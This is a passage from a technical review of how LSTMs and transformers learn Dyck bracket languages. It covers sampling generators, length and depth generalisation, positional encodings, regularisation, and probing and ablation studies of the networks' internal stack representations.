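The generator stops at once with probability 2/3. Otherwise it writes one pair and draws two more strings in the same way, one to go inside the pair and one to follow it. The average number of pairs, M, therefore satisfies

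$$M = \tfrac13\,(1 + 2M)$$

which gives M = 1. Two thirds of the strings are empty, and fewer than 2 per cent have ten pairs or more.

To find how often strings nest deeply, let $p_d$ be the chance that a string goes deeper than d. Any nonempty string goes deeper than 0, so $p_0$ = 1/3. A string stays within depth d if it is empty, or if the part inside its first pair stays within d − 1 and the part after that pair stays within d:

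$$1 - p_d = \tfrac23 + \tfrac13\,(1 - p_{d-1})(1 - p_d)$$

Solving for $p_d$ gives $1/p_d = 2/p_{d-1} + 1$. Starting from 3, the values of $1/p_d$ are 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, which means

$$p_d = \frac{1}{2^{d+2} - 1}$$

| Depth d | Chance of going deeper | Expected number in 10,000 strings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 15 | 667 |
| 4 | 1 in 63 | 159 |
| 8 | 1 in 1,023 | 10 |
| 12 | 1 in 16,383 | 0.6 |

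About one string in a thousand nests deeper than 8 levels. A training set of 10,000 strings would very probably contain none deeper than 15, so it would be as consistent with a language limited to depth 15 as with Dyck-1. A test set from the same generator would hardly ever contain a string that distinguishes the two.

Bhattamishra and colleagues used a generator that produces longer strings. It wraps a string in a pair of brackets with probability 0.5, joins two strings with probability 0.25 and stops with probability 0.25. The average number of bracket pairs, M, would have to satisfy M = 0.5(1 + M) + 0.25 × 2M, which has no finite solution. The sample therefore depends heavily on the length limits, which were 2 to 50 symbols in training.

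To check that the networks had not merely adapted to these probabilities, the researchers also tested them on strings generated with two other settings. With probabilities of 0.6 for wrapping and 0.15 for joining, strings would average six bracket pairs without length limits. With 0.4 and 0.35, two derivations in seven would never end. Changing the probabilities made little difference at the training lengths. In all three settings, the LSTMs scored 99.1 to 99.6 per cent on Dyck-2, and the transformers 94.4 to 95.1 per cent. The researchers also generated every string of up to ten symbols that a trained LSTM's predictions allowed, and obtained exactly the 1,619 Dyck-2 strings of those lengths.

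### Sampling at a fixed length

Another method, used in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, is to fix the number of pairs and draw uniformly from all balanced strings of that size. The first generator also makes all strings of the same length equally likely, because it uses its first rule n times and its second n + 1 times for every string with n pairs. The two methods differ only in how often each length occurs.

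That difference greatly affects depth. Uniformly drawn strings with n pairs have an average depth of roughly √(πn) − 1.5, or about 9 for 32 pairs and 27 for 256. The first generator would produce a string deeper than 26 about once in 268 million attempts.

Under uniform sampling, a depth limit also changes how often a network has to make a difficult prediction. With one bracket type, the set of legal next symbols depends only on whether the depth is 0, at the limit or in between. In long strings sampled this way with a limit of 4, about one position in twelve is at depth 0 and about one in twelve is at depth 4. A string of 256 pairs reaches each of these depths about 43 times. Without the limit, a string of the same length returns to depth 0 about three times, including the return at its end.

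About a quarter of long strings with unbounded depth return to depth 0 only at the end. So if all the strings have the same length, a model that gives the same list of answers for every string, whatever its brackets, will get about 25 per cent of Dyck-1 strings completely right. The transformers that failed on Dyck-1 strings of 128 pairs or more scored between 20 and 33 per cent, so their scores are no evidence of partial success.

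A third method makes sure that training strings reach every depth the language allows. Yao and colleagues, following Hewitt and colleagues, choose at random whether to push, pop or end. The number of steps needed to reach depth m this way is proportional to m², so the longest training string grows with the depth limit, from 84 symbols for depth 3 to 180 for depth 5, 700 for depth 10 and 1,620 for depth 15.

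### Separating length from depth

Because longer random strings tend to be deeper, a drop in accuracy on longer strings could come from the greater length or the greater depth. Bhattamishra and colleagues separated the two by comparing LSTMs with and without a depth limit, as described earlier. They also trained transformers in the same way and repeated the comparison on Dyck-3 and Dyck-4. The table gives the percentage of strings for which every prediction was right.

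| Language and network | 52–100 symbols, no depth limit | 52–100 symbols, depth at most 10 | 102–150 symbols, depth at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2, LSTM | 75.1 | 99.6 | 96.0 |
| Dyck-2, transformer | 21.8 | 92.1 | 36.3 |
| Dyck-3, LSTM | 54.0 | 96.3 | 89.5 |
| Dyck-3, transformer | 26.2 | 48.9 | 6.4 |
| Dyck-4, LSTM | 50.7 | 95.1 | 87.0 |
| Dyck-4, transformer | 36.6 | 49.3 | 5.6 |

As with the LSTM, much of the transformer's difficulty on Dyck-2 strings of 52 to 100 symbols comes from depth. But the transformer also has trouble with length, and its accuracy falls to 36.3 per cent on strings of 102 to 150 symbols that are no deeper than those in training. With three or four bracket types, it already fails on about half of the strings of 52 to 100 symbols. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that the transformer fails because it receives position codes that did not appear in training.

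The opposite test kept all strings between 2 and 100 symbols and raised the depth. The networks trained on depths up to 15 and were then tested on five sets, each one level deeper than the last. Both kinds of network did gradually worse as depth increased, but the transformers did better than the LSTMs on all three languages. An experiment would therefore favour the LSTM if it extended only the length and the transformer if it extended only the depth.

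### Training for one at the expense of the other

Adding deeply nested strings to the training set can make a network worse on long strings. Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, trained networks to recognise arithmetic expressions built from numbers, plus and times signs, and brackets. One was a neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all use the same learned rule to update themselves repeatedly from their immediate neighbours. Another was a two-layer transformer with about 166,000 weights.

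Training expressions had at most 12 symbols, and most had little or no nesting. Both networks then classified flat expressions of 1,000 symbols perfectly, but failed once brackets were nested two deep. The transformer scored 0 per cent on the five-symbol expression `((id))`, where `id` stands for a number.

Wei then made about 30 per cent of the training examples nested 2 to 4 levels deep. After this change, the cellular automaton handled pure nesting up to depth 10 and the transformer up to depth 7. But the transformer's accuracy on long flat expressions fell to 74.5 per cent at 100 symbols and 75 per cent at 1,000, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The cellular automaton showed a similar trade-off, so Wei suspects the training procedure rather than either architecture.

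The limit of 12 symbols may have caused much of the conflict. An expression nested four deep takes at least nine symbols, so no training example could be both deep and long. A longer limit might remove the trade-off. The original success on long expressions is also weak evidence about nesting, because a finite-state machine can check that numbers and operators alternate. Wei's experiment still shows that a model can be perfectly accurate at 80 times the training length and fail completely on a slightly deeper string.

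### Long distances in shallow strings

A string can also be difficult because a bracket stays open for a long time, even if the nesting is shallow. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* tests this with Dyck-(30,5). The training strings are random and have at most 40 symbols. The test strings follow a regular pattern, of which the simplest example is

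```
[()()()()()()...
```

After every symbol, the network has to output the closing bracket that matches the top of the stack. In the string `[()()()...`, the correct output after each `(` is `)`, which depends only on the last symbol. After each `)` it is `]`, which depends on the first bracket of the string. The network therefore has to retain `[` throughout, even though the depth never exceeds 2. No bracket in the training strings stays open for more than 39 steps, but one in the test strings can stay open for thousands.

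A network that no longer stores the first bracket can still get every second answer right, so a score of about 50 per cent is a failure. The LSTM, Mamba and transformer baselines became unreliable on strings slightly longer than those in training. A recurrent network that updated its state five times per symbol, using the same weights each time, stayed about 80 per cent accurate on strings of up to 100,000 symbols. If all its errors were on answers that depend on the first bracket, it got about 60 per cent of those right.

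The network with the additional updates used attention inside its recurrent loop, so attention itself was not the obstacle. Expressivity wasn't the obstacle either, because ordinary transformers can represent Dyck-(30,5). But the experiment changes the pattern and the length together, so it doesn't show how the ordinary transformer would have done on regular strings of 40 symbols.

Random test strings make it harder to see when a network forgets an open bracket over a long span, because their outer brackets often close early and the network can then discard them. Adding a few strings in which one bracket stays open from beginning to end would test memory over the whole length without increasing the nesting depth.

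### A position code that generalises

Yao and colleagues compared three positional encodings while keeping the language and the rest of the training procedure the same. The encodings were sine and cosine waves, learned vectors, and a single fixed number, i/6000 for position i, which the network kept separate from the entries that describe the symbol. The networks trained on Dyck-(8,10) strings of up to 700 symbols and then predicted the types of closing brackets in strings of 701 to 1,400 symbols.

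All three position encodings worked at the training lengths if the transformer had at least two layers. On the longer strings, only the fixed number gave near-perfect accuracy, and it did so even with ten layers. The learned vectors for positions beyond 700 had never been trained. The waves assign a code to every position, but the network had never learned to use the codes beyond 700. The fixed number keeps rising, so a rule such as "prefer the later of two positions" can still work.

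The extended test covered sixteen languages with 2 to 128 bracket types and depth limits from 3 to 15. A two-layer transformer with the fixed number scored above 99.9 per cent at the training lengths and above 94 per cent at up to twice those lengths. A one-layer LSTM scored below 80 per cent on three of the languages: Dyck-(32,15), Dyck-(128,10) and Dyck-(128,15).

The comparison with the LSTM depends on limiting every network to at most 50 entries per layer. Hewitt and colleagues' construction would need 200 to 300 for these three languages. The result supports the claim Yao and colleagues set out to test, that transformers need fewer entries per position, but it does not show that a larger LSTM would fail.

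The fixed-number encoding did best on long bracket strings but did worse than learned vectors on English. Yao and colleagues trained a language model with each encoding to fill in missing words in Wikipedia text. The final validation loss, where lower is better, was 1.55 with the fixed number and 1.31 with learned vectors.

### What the start token adds

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang trained transformers on Dyck-k without a depth limit. In the two-layer networks, the second layer often attended almost entirely to the top of the stack or, when no bracket was open, to the start token, which the researchers proposed can represent an empty stack. This pattern became less regular as depth increased. Yao and colleagues cite the work as evidence that transformers can learn these languages from examples, despite proofs that some idealised transformers cannot recognise them.

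A start token can also reveal position, so two experiments that both report "no positional encoding" may give their networks different information. If only one experiment uses a start token, only its network can use that token to count the symbols it has read.

### One success in 135 runs

In October 2026, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* tested length generalisation across a wider range of settings. It combined nine positional encodings with three model sizes and trained each of the 27 configurations five times. The encodings included sine and cosine waves, several that represent the distance between two symbols, and two versions without a position code. Training strings had 8 to 32 bracket pairs and test strings had up to 256. A run succeeded if it got at least 90 per cent of strings completely right at every tested string size.

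On Dyck-1 without a depth limit, one of 135 runs succeeded. Its network was medium-sized, with four layers and no positional encoding, and each input string began with an added start token. No run succeeded on Dyck-2, or on either language with a depth limit of 4.

The role of the added token is uncertain. Every bracket string in the experiment already began with a start symbol, so the successful network apparently received two fixed symbols before the first bracket. Configurations with no position code and only the ordinary start symbol failed, although Hayakawa and Sato's constructions need only one such symbol. With only one success in five runs, the difference between using one symbol and using two may be due to chance.

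A separate experiment trained and tested transformers on strings of the same length. All had four layers and a rotary encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on their position. The training sets had between 256 and 65,536 strings. The transformers learned both languages at every length up to 256 pairs when depth was limited to 4, but without the limit they reached 90 per cent only up to 64 pairs.

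The results reverse when the test moves to longer strings. A transformer trained on unbounded Dyck-1 strings of at most 32 pairs could handle 256 pairs, while none trained directly on 256 pairs could. The experiments also differed in setup, since only the test on longer strings used 27 configurations. Sampling may also have contributed, because a bounded string of 256 pairs requires the network to recognise depths 0 and 4 about 43 times each, whereas an unbounded one reaches depth 0 about three times and has no upper limit to enforce.

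### How the theories' predictions fared

The same work compares its results with seven theories of what transformers can do. The earlier section on transformers introduced four of them: the star-free languages, AC⁰, TC⁰ and C-RASP. Two more concern communication. MPC treats the positions as small computers that exchange messages, and BAPO limits how much information can pass from the first part of a string to the rest. The seventh, Sensitivity, predicts that a task is hard to learn if changing one input bit often changes the answer. It applies only to functions of random bits, so it makes no prediction for brackets.

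| | Dyck-1, depth at most 4 | Dyck-1, no limit | Dyck-2, depth at most 4 | Dyck-2, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO | easy | hard | easy | hard |
| C-RASP | easy | easy | easy | hard |
| TC⁰ and MPC | easy | easy | easy | easy |
| **Learned 256 pairs when trained on 256** | yes | no | yes | no |
| **Handled 256 pairs when trained on 32 or fewer** | no | yes, in one run | no | no |

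When the networks train and test on strings of the same length, the star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO predictions are right for all four languages, and C-RASP is right for three. On longer strings, C-RASP is right for two languages and each of the other theories for one. Across all the tasks, including those without brackets, C-RASP matches the results most often, on 16 of 19 tasks at the training length and 13 of 16 on longer strings.

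Without the one successful run on longer bracket strings, Dyck-1 would have counted as hard, and C-RASP would have been no more accurate on these four languages than the star-free account. C-RASP programs compile into transformers, so if C-RASP classes a language as easy, suitable weights exist, and a failed run shows only that training did not find them. TC⁰ is an upper limit, so classing a language as easy on that basis means only that the theory does not rule it out.

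### Why the two transformer experiments disagree

Yao and colleagues found near-perfect length generalisation on bounded brackets in 2021, and the 2026 experiment found none. Several settings differ:

| Setting | 2021 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket types | 2 to 128 | 1 or 2 |
| Depth limit | 3 to 15 | 4, 8 or none |
| Longest training string | 84 to 1,620 symbols, depending on the depth limit | 64 brackets |
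| Training data | 2 million symbols | 8,192 strings, or about 330,000 brackets |
| Longest test string | twice the training limit | eight times the training limit |
| Position code | sine and cosine waves, learned vectors or one fixed number | nine options, none of them one fixed number |
| Attention heads per layer | 1 | 2, 4 or 8 |
| What the score measures | types of closing brackets | complete sets of legal symbols throughout the string |

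Positional encoding is the best-supported explanation for the disagreement, because Yao and colleagues varied it on its own. In both their experiment and the 2026 one, transformers with sine and cosine encodings failed on longer strings. The disagreement is about transformers that encode position with a fixed number, which the 2026 experiment did not include.

Differences in scoring explain part of the gap. A string of 256 pairs requires 513 correct sets, one before the first bracket and one after each bracket. If errors were independent, a network would have to be right at 99.98 per cent of positions to get 90 per cent of such strings completely right. Predicting closing brackets also doesn't test whether the network recognises the depth limit or where a string may end, and it is trivial with one bracket type.

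The longer test range probably contributed too, and the smaller amount of training data may have as well. Yao and colleagues also found that more than one attention head hurt their results. A lack of deep training strings is a less likely cause, because uniform strings of 32 pairs often reach the depth limit of 4.

An experimenter could separate these causes by adding the fixed number to the 2026 set-up and reporting both scores at two, four and eight times the training length. If the fixed number succeeded under the stricter score, the encoding would explain most of the disagreement. If it succeeded only on closing brackets, the 2021 result would show only that the network finds the type of the stack top in longer strings, without tracking the depth exactly.

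### What training minimises

Training usually minimises the network's prediction error on the training strings, often with a penalty for large weights. This penalty is a form of regularisation, meant to stop the network from fitting chance patterns in the sample. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested whether training with such an objective would preserve a correct solution by continuing to train recurrent networks that already predicted the true probabilities.

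An evolutionary search changed both the weights and the structure of the networks. It used one of four objectives. One was minimum description length, the total number of bits for the network and the data, which Lan and colleagues also used. Two others penalised the absolute or squared size of the weights. The fourth had no penalty, only a cap on the network's complexity. The figures show how far the final network's loss lay above the best possible value on test strings, or below it on training strings:

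| Objective | Dyck-1, training | Dyck-1, test | Dyck-2, training | Dyck-2, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum description length | 0.0% | +0.1% | +0.4% | +2.0% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | −3.6% | +7.5% | −5.3% | +16.1% |
| Penalty on squared weights | −4.2% | +10.7% | −5.9% | +21.3% |
| No penalty | −2.5% | +15.1% | −6.1% | +12.5% |

Negative figures mean the network fits the training sample better than the true grammar does. With the usual objectives, the search therefore replaced a perfect network with one that fit chance patterns in the sample. Some of the resulting networks assigned zero probability to a symbol the grammar allows.

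Much of the decline in test performance came from letting the networks grow. When the search could change only the weights, the test gap on Dyck-1 was 1.1 to 1.3 per cent for the usual objectives and 0.1 per cent for minimum description length. Ordinary gradient training also made the perfect Dyck-1 network worse on the test strings, with or without a weight penalty, but this was not tested with minimum description length.

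The minimum description length objective also replaced the perfect Dyck-2 network, which took 579 bits to describe, with one that took 327. The smaller network needed only 9 more bits to describe the training data, so the total description was shorter. By Abudy and colleagues' own criterion, a test loss above the optimum indicates a flawed solution. With this amount of data, the shortest description was an approximation of Dyck-2, though a better one than the other objectives produced.

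The test set contained every string up to a certain length, weighted by its probability. Deep strings are rare under a random grammar, so they add little to the overall score. A model with a gap of 2 per cent could still fail completely at greater depths.

### What a report has to state

An accuracy on a bracket language can be interpreted only alongside the settings that produced it:

- **The generator:** its rules and probabilities, any limits on length, and the lengths and depths that actually occurred in the training and test strings.
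- **The change at test time:** whether test strings are longer, deeper or differently patterned than the training strings, and how long the oldest open bracket has to stay in memory.
- **The language:** the number of bracket types and the depth limit. For small bounded languages, the report should also say how many of the test stacks occurred in training.
- **The beginning of the string and the position code:** how many fixed symbols come first, and how the network encodes positions beyond the training range. A formula such as i/6000 is more informative than "absolute positions".
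- **The training:** the objective, any weight penalty, the number of different strings and the number of passes through them.
- **The choice of runs:** how many runs there were and which strings decided the winner. Bhattamishra and colleagues, for example, averaged the five best of about 144 transformer settings but of only about 56 recurrent ones, and stopped training early if accuracy reached 99 per cent on all the test ranges, including the longer strings.
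- **The score of a trivial rule:** what a network would get on the same strings by using only the last symbol, or by giving the same answers every time.

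## What trained networks compute when they pass

A network that names every closing bracket correctly may or may not keep anything like a stack. Three claims need separate evidence: that the network's answers are right, that the contents of the stack can be read from its activations (the numbers it computes before answering), and that the network uses those numbers to produce the answer. After `([]{`, for example, a network may correctly answer `}` while its activations hold a record of both open brackets. To test whether the network uses that record, an experimenter has to change it and see whether the answer changes.

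Researchers use four methods for this work:

- Probing trains a small extra model to predict a quantity, such as the depth, from the activations.
- Ablation removes part of the activations, often the part a probe relies on, and measures how much accuracy falls.
- Attention masking stops one position from attending to another.
- Activation patching copies activations from a run on one string into a run on another and checks whether the answer follows.

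Most of the probes here are linear, which means that they multiply each entry of an activation vector h by a weight and add up the results. Such a probe measures how far h extends in one direction, w. If w has length 1, ablation removes that direction by computing

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

and the same method can remove several directions at once.

### Depth, distance and the stack top

Sharma and colleagues applied all four methods to transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. They trained the transformers on Dyck-(20,10) and on four harder languages with 20 to 40 bracket types and depth limits of 10 to 18. They looked for the depth, the stack top and the number of steps between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs.

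The top of the stack was the easiest to find. A linear probe identified it with 100 per cent accuracy on Dyck-(20,10). The second layer also put 98 to 99.7 per cent of its attention weight on the bracket at the top of the stack. Evenly spread attention would have put about 1.3 per cent there.

Depth and distance were harder for the probes to predict. The table shows the correlation between the probes' predictions and the true values, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. The longer and deeper strings were outside the probes' training range but within the transformers'.

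| Quantity | Strings like the probe's training strings | Longer strings | Deeper strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Distance | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Even on familiar strings, the distance probe had a larger squared error than it would have had by always guessing the average distance, so "decodable" overstates the distance result. The depth probe did better, particularly on the harder languages, where it accounted for 71 to 89 per cent of the variation in depth.

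On the harder languages, removing the depth direction did not reduce accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions from their partners. Masking attention to the stack top reduced it by 0.967, from almost 1 to almost 0, while masking a random position reduced it by only 0.014. The network therefore could not recover the opening bracket's type without attending to that bracket.

Sharma and colleagues used activation patching to test when the network moves information about a bracket's type. They changed the type of one opening bracket, which made the network name the wrong closing bracket. They then restored activations from the original string at the position where the network had to name the closing bracket. This never corrected the answer when done before the second layer's attention, and always did when done afterwards. Sharma and colleagues note that the later restoration was certain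 to work, because everything after that point depends only on the restored vector. The earlier failure is more informative because it shows that the bracket's type had not reached this position before the second layer's attention.

Another training run solved the same language just as well but found the matching bracket in the first layer. The layers used also varied between runs in a small experiment with English-like sentences, where the network had to choose a verb form that agreed with a subject separated from it by up to three other nouns. In three of four runs, masking the second layer's attention to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth run also used the first layer, and its accuracy fell sharply only when both layers' attention to the subject was masked.

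### Does the network use depth?

Sharma and colleagues conclude that depth and distance are not necessary for the network's behaviour. But they probed and ablated the vectors after the last layer. By then, attention had retrieved the opening bracket, so the network no longer needed the depth to find it.

Another of their tests suggests that the network does use this information earlier. They removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Removing 8 to 32 directions reduced attention to the stack top by 0.78 to 0.89. Such a drop would be expected if the network uses depth to find the right bracket, as Yao and colleagues' two-layer construction does. The evidence is incomplete because Sharma and colleagues give no figures for removing random directions from the queries and keys.

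The choice of directions matters a great deal. When they removed directions from the last layer's 64-entry vectors, random ones did more harm than those the distance probe used:

| Directions removed | Loss of accuracy, distance probe's directions | Loss of accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

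The distance probe apparently identified a part of the vector that the output layer hardly uses. A random set of directions is more likely to overlap with the part that encodes the bracket's type.

*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) appears to contradict the result for depth. Singh trained one-layer transformers to predict the legal next symbols in Shuffle-Dyck, where brackets of different types may cross. The networks made no mistakes on the validation strings. Singh then trained a probe to read the depth of one bracket type and removed the probe's main direction from the final vectors. With six bracket types, the share of strings predicted entirely correctly fell to almost zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

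The two results are compatible because the tasks require different information at the output. In Shuffle-Dyck, a closing bracket is legal exactly when the count of unclosed brackets of that type is above zero, so the output layer needs the counts. Sharma and colleagues scored only the type of a closing bracket. Once attention has located the matching opening bracket, the output layer can predict that type without information about the depth.

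Singh's intervention also tests only the last step of the computation. It edits the final vectors and passes them to the output layer without rerunning the transformer, so it shows that the output layer uses the counts but not how the network computes them. Singh calls these counts stack representations, but they don't record the order of different brackets.

### When ablation leaves a copy behind

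Both studies assume that removing a probe's direction removes the information the probe decodes. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this by training a new probe after the ablation. In a transformer trained to output the depth of Dyck-2 strings, the new probe decoded depth perfectly, as the original had before the ablation. Even so, the ablation lowered the transformer's accuracy by almost a third.

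Jiang explains this with a vector that stores the same value twice, h = (y, y). If a probe reads the first entry and an experimenter sets that entry to 0, the vector becomes (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second entry. The network's accuracy collapses if its next layer uses the first entry and stays the same if it uses the second, although the vector still contains y in both cases.

A more thorough method removes one direction, trains a new probe, removes the direction that probe uses, and repeats. Jiang applied this to several kinds of network with 128-entry vectors. The figures show how much of their accuracy above chance the networks lost on Dyck-2 depth after 32 removals:

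| Network | Probe directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 83% | 4% |
| Mamba | 56% | 3% |
| Mamba-2 | 67% | 1% |
| LSTM | 57% | 28% |
| GRU | 73% | 14% |

Even 100 removals did not erase the depth completely. A new probe on the transformer was still right 31 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent by chance. These networks were also trained to output the depth, so they would be expected to need it. The experiment is useful as a check on the method. On two other tasks, removing one direction lowered performance by at most 4.9 per cent, but removing many usually lowered it by 78 to 98 per cent.

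The small losses that Sharma and colleagues found after ablation don't show that the network can do without depth or distance, because copies of that information may remain. Their masking result doesn't depend on erasing information from a vector, and the large loss shows that no other route made up for the blocked one. Singh's result shows that the output layer relies on the removed direction. It doesn't support Singh's further suggestion that the vectors encode the count in no other way, which would require a new probe to test.

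### Many attention patterns for one language

Attention to the stack top is easy to understand, but other solutions exist. Wen and colleagues worked out which second-layer attention patterns let a two-layer transformer predict bounded Dyck strings optimally at any length, assuming that the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket.

Their answer is a balance condition. Complete pairs have no effect on what may come next, so their contributions to the second layer should cancel. Let o be an opening bracket, c its partner, and q the closing bracket at which the network is making its prediction. The condition requires the attention score for o minus the score for c to be the same number, a, whatever q is. If $\mathbf{e}$ stands for a vector from the first layer, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ turn such vectors into queries and keys, this means

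$$(\mathbf{e}_o - \mathbf{e}_c)^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,(\mathbf{e}_q - \mathbf{e}_{q'}) = 0$$

for any two closing brackets q and q′ at which some bracket is still open.

Attention turns a score $s$ into a weight proportional to $e^s$. If the score of an opening bracket $o$ always exceeds that of its matching closing bracket $c$ by $a$, then $o$ always receives $e^a$ times as much weight as $c$. If the value vector of $c$ is also $-e^a$ times that of $o$, their contributions cancel, so the total includes only the brackets that are still open.

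In the simplest case, a is 0 and attention is completely even. Each opening bracket then contributes a vector for its type and level, and its partner contributes the same vector with a minus sign. For the prefix `([]{}`, the sum is

$$v_{(,1} + v_{[,2} - v_{[,2} + v_{\{,2} - v_{\{,2} = v_{(,1}$$

The resulting vector identifies `(` as the open bracket, so the next closing bracket must be `)`. Averaging over the string shortens this vector, but layer normalisation restores its length. If several brackets are open, the sum contains a vector for each, and the feed-forward network uses the depth to select the one for the most recently opened bracket. An attention map of this network would be uniformly grey and show no sign of a stack.

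Wen and colleagues prove that the cancellation is necessary by repeatedly inserting the same complete pair of brackets into a prefix, which never changes the correct prediction. If each pair left even a small remainder, the remainders would add up and eventually overwhelm the information about the open brackets. The network would then give nearly the same answer for prefixes that need different closing brackets. The proof assumes that every bracket contributes something to the total. An approximate version covers networks that are nearly optimal on strings of limited length.

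Training also produced varied attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head transformers on Dyck-(2,4) strings of fewer than 28 symbols. All reached at least 97 per cent accuracy on closing brackets, but most did not attend mainly to the stack top. They compared 40 runs that differed only in their random starting weights, summing the squared differences between two runs' attention weights on one prefix. This sum averaged 2.20 with a positional encoding and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random attention patterns. It fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer to provide only each bracket's type and depth.

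Wen and colleagues also used the balance condition in training, adding a penalty whenever putting a nested block of complete pairs in front of a string changed the network's predictions for that string. The penalty reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, around 16 times the training length.

Sharma and colleagues found attention to the stack top in nearly every run, while Wen and colleagues found it only occasionally. The size of the language may explain the difference. The cancelling solution uses a separate vector for each combination of type and level. Wen and colleagues used Dyck-(2,4), whose 8 combinations fit easily into their networks' 50 entries. Sharma and colleagues used Dyck-(20,10), which has 200 combinations, and their networks had at most 64 entries. Attending to one bracket avoids having to keep so many vectors apart in a sum. Increasing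 the number of types and levels while keeping the network and training the same would test this explanation.

### What a single part can reveal

A clear attention pattern can be as misleading as an unclear one. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to copy Dyck strings with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Its head appeared to attend only to closing brackets, which doesn't help it copy opening ones. The network did not need attention to copy, because a transformer layer adds its output to its input vector, so each symbol can pass straight through.

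Examining a single weight matrix also may not reveal what a network computes. Wen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large transformer with random weights can be made to closely approximate any given smaller one by setting some of its weights to zero. Some layers then carry out the smaller network's computation, while the others pass their input on almost unchanged. Two networks that compute different functions can therefore have an identical matrix in the same position. The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but not that ordinary training produces them.

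These results are evidence against examining one component in isolation, an approach Wen and colleagues call "myopic". Researchers may still be able to explain a particular network by tracing how its parts work together and testing the explanation with interventions. Masking, for instance, would distinguish a network that depends on the stack top from one that spreads its attention evenly.

An explanation based on a simplified copy of a whole network can also be wrong about how the original handles strings unlike those in its training data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues simplified transformers trained on Dyck languages, for example by keeping only the main directions of their internal vectors. The simplified models closely matched the originals on strings like those in training, but less closely on strings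 that tested generalisation, such as more deeply nested ones.

### Reading the whole stack

Predicting the next closing bracket requires only the top item on the stack, but Shi, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Bounded Context-Free-Grammar via LSTM and the Transformer*, trained networks to output every item on the stack at every step, along with the automaton's state and the next symbol. The languages included Dyck-(k,m) with up to 20 bracket types and depth limits of up to 40.

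Researchers compared two ways of reading the stack from the network's vector. The first divided the vector into segments, one for the state and one for each stack position, and used the same small network to read every stack segment. The second used a separate reader for each position and let each one read the whole vector, so the network had to learn how to arrange the stack within it. LSTMs and transformers did about equally well with fixed segments. With separate readers, accuracy on the stack fell sharply for LSTMs and much less for transformers.

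The same difference appeared when the networks parsed short commands such as "jump left and turn opposite left". All the networks in this table could see only the words so far:

| Network | Perplexity, fixed segments | Perplexity, no segments | Stack accuracy, fixed segments | Stack accuracy, no segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.705 | 2.705 | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| LSTM, four times as wide | 2.706 | 2.708 | 91.3% | 35.0% |
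| Transformer | 2.710 | 2.713 | 91.0% | 76.6% |
| Transformer, four times as wide | 2.708 | 2.710 | 91.3% | 90.6% |

The two smaller LSTMs predicted the next word equally well, although the stack was readable from one and almost unreadable from the other. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a network has a complete, accessible stack. The grammar of these commands has no recursion, so a network can predict the next word without handling deep nesting.

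Shi and colleagues conclude that LSTMs fall behind in practice because they fail to separate the stack's items within their hidden state. Hewitt and colleagues' slots show that this separation is possible, so the difficulty would be in learning it. But in the comparison, the readers for fixed segments also shared their weights across all stack positions and so learned from more examples. Some of the LSTM's loss may therefore come from its readers rather than from how it stores the stack.

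Shi and colleagues later trained the same networks to accept or reject strings. Training on the stack first generally helped the LSTMs, particularly on Dyck languages, but made the transformers worse on two simpler languages. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers may recognise languages by methods unlike a pushdown automaton's.

### Recovering a grammar from a network

Researchers have also tried to infer a network's rules from its answers, without examining its activations. Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained LSTMs with ten hidden units per layer on 10,000 strings from each of 15 languages. They counted a string as accepted if the network gave a high enough probability to every symbol and to the end of the string.

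An existing algorithm then questioned each network and built a series of finite-state machines, each a better approximation than the last. For a's followed by equally many b's, an ideal series begins like this:

```
machine 1:  ab
machine 2:  ab, aabb
machine 3:  ab, aabb, aaabbb
```

Each machine extends the previous one by inserting another `ab` in the middle. Yellin and Weiss's method finds such repeated insertions and turns them into grammar rules, in this case S → ab and S → aSb. Real series of machines contain errors, so the method discards any insertion that occurs only once.

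The method recovered a correct grammar for ten of the 15 languages, including Dyck-2 and Dyck-4 (without the empty string). The grammar for Dyck-3 was nearly right, but it lacked some rules and contained a wrong one because the same error had appeared twice. Three of the four failures involved brackets that could take alternative forms, such as `ab` or `c`. These alternatives appeared in the machines at different steps, and the method could not recombine them. In the fourth failure, the machines wrongly required a particular letter between every pair of brackets.

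Extracting a correct grammar from an LSTM does not show that the LSTM learned the unbounded language. Yellin and Weiss deliberately extend the network's rules to depths where its own answers become unreliable. At fixed precision the network is a finite-state machine, and the grammar's recursion comes from assuming that the observed pattern of insertions continues for ever. The method also covers only some context-free languages, excluding palindromes with a centre mark.

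### Parsing grammars with several levels

The symbols in a bracket string show where each part begins and ends, but with other grammars a parser has to identify both the boundaries and the nonterminal that generated each part. The standard method for probabilistic grammars is the inside algorithm, which calculates the probability that each nonterminal generates each stretch of the string. It starts with single symbols and combines the results for shorter stretches to get those for longer ones.

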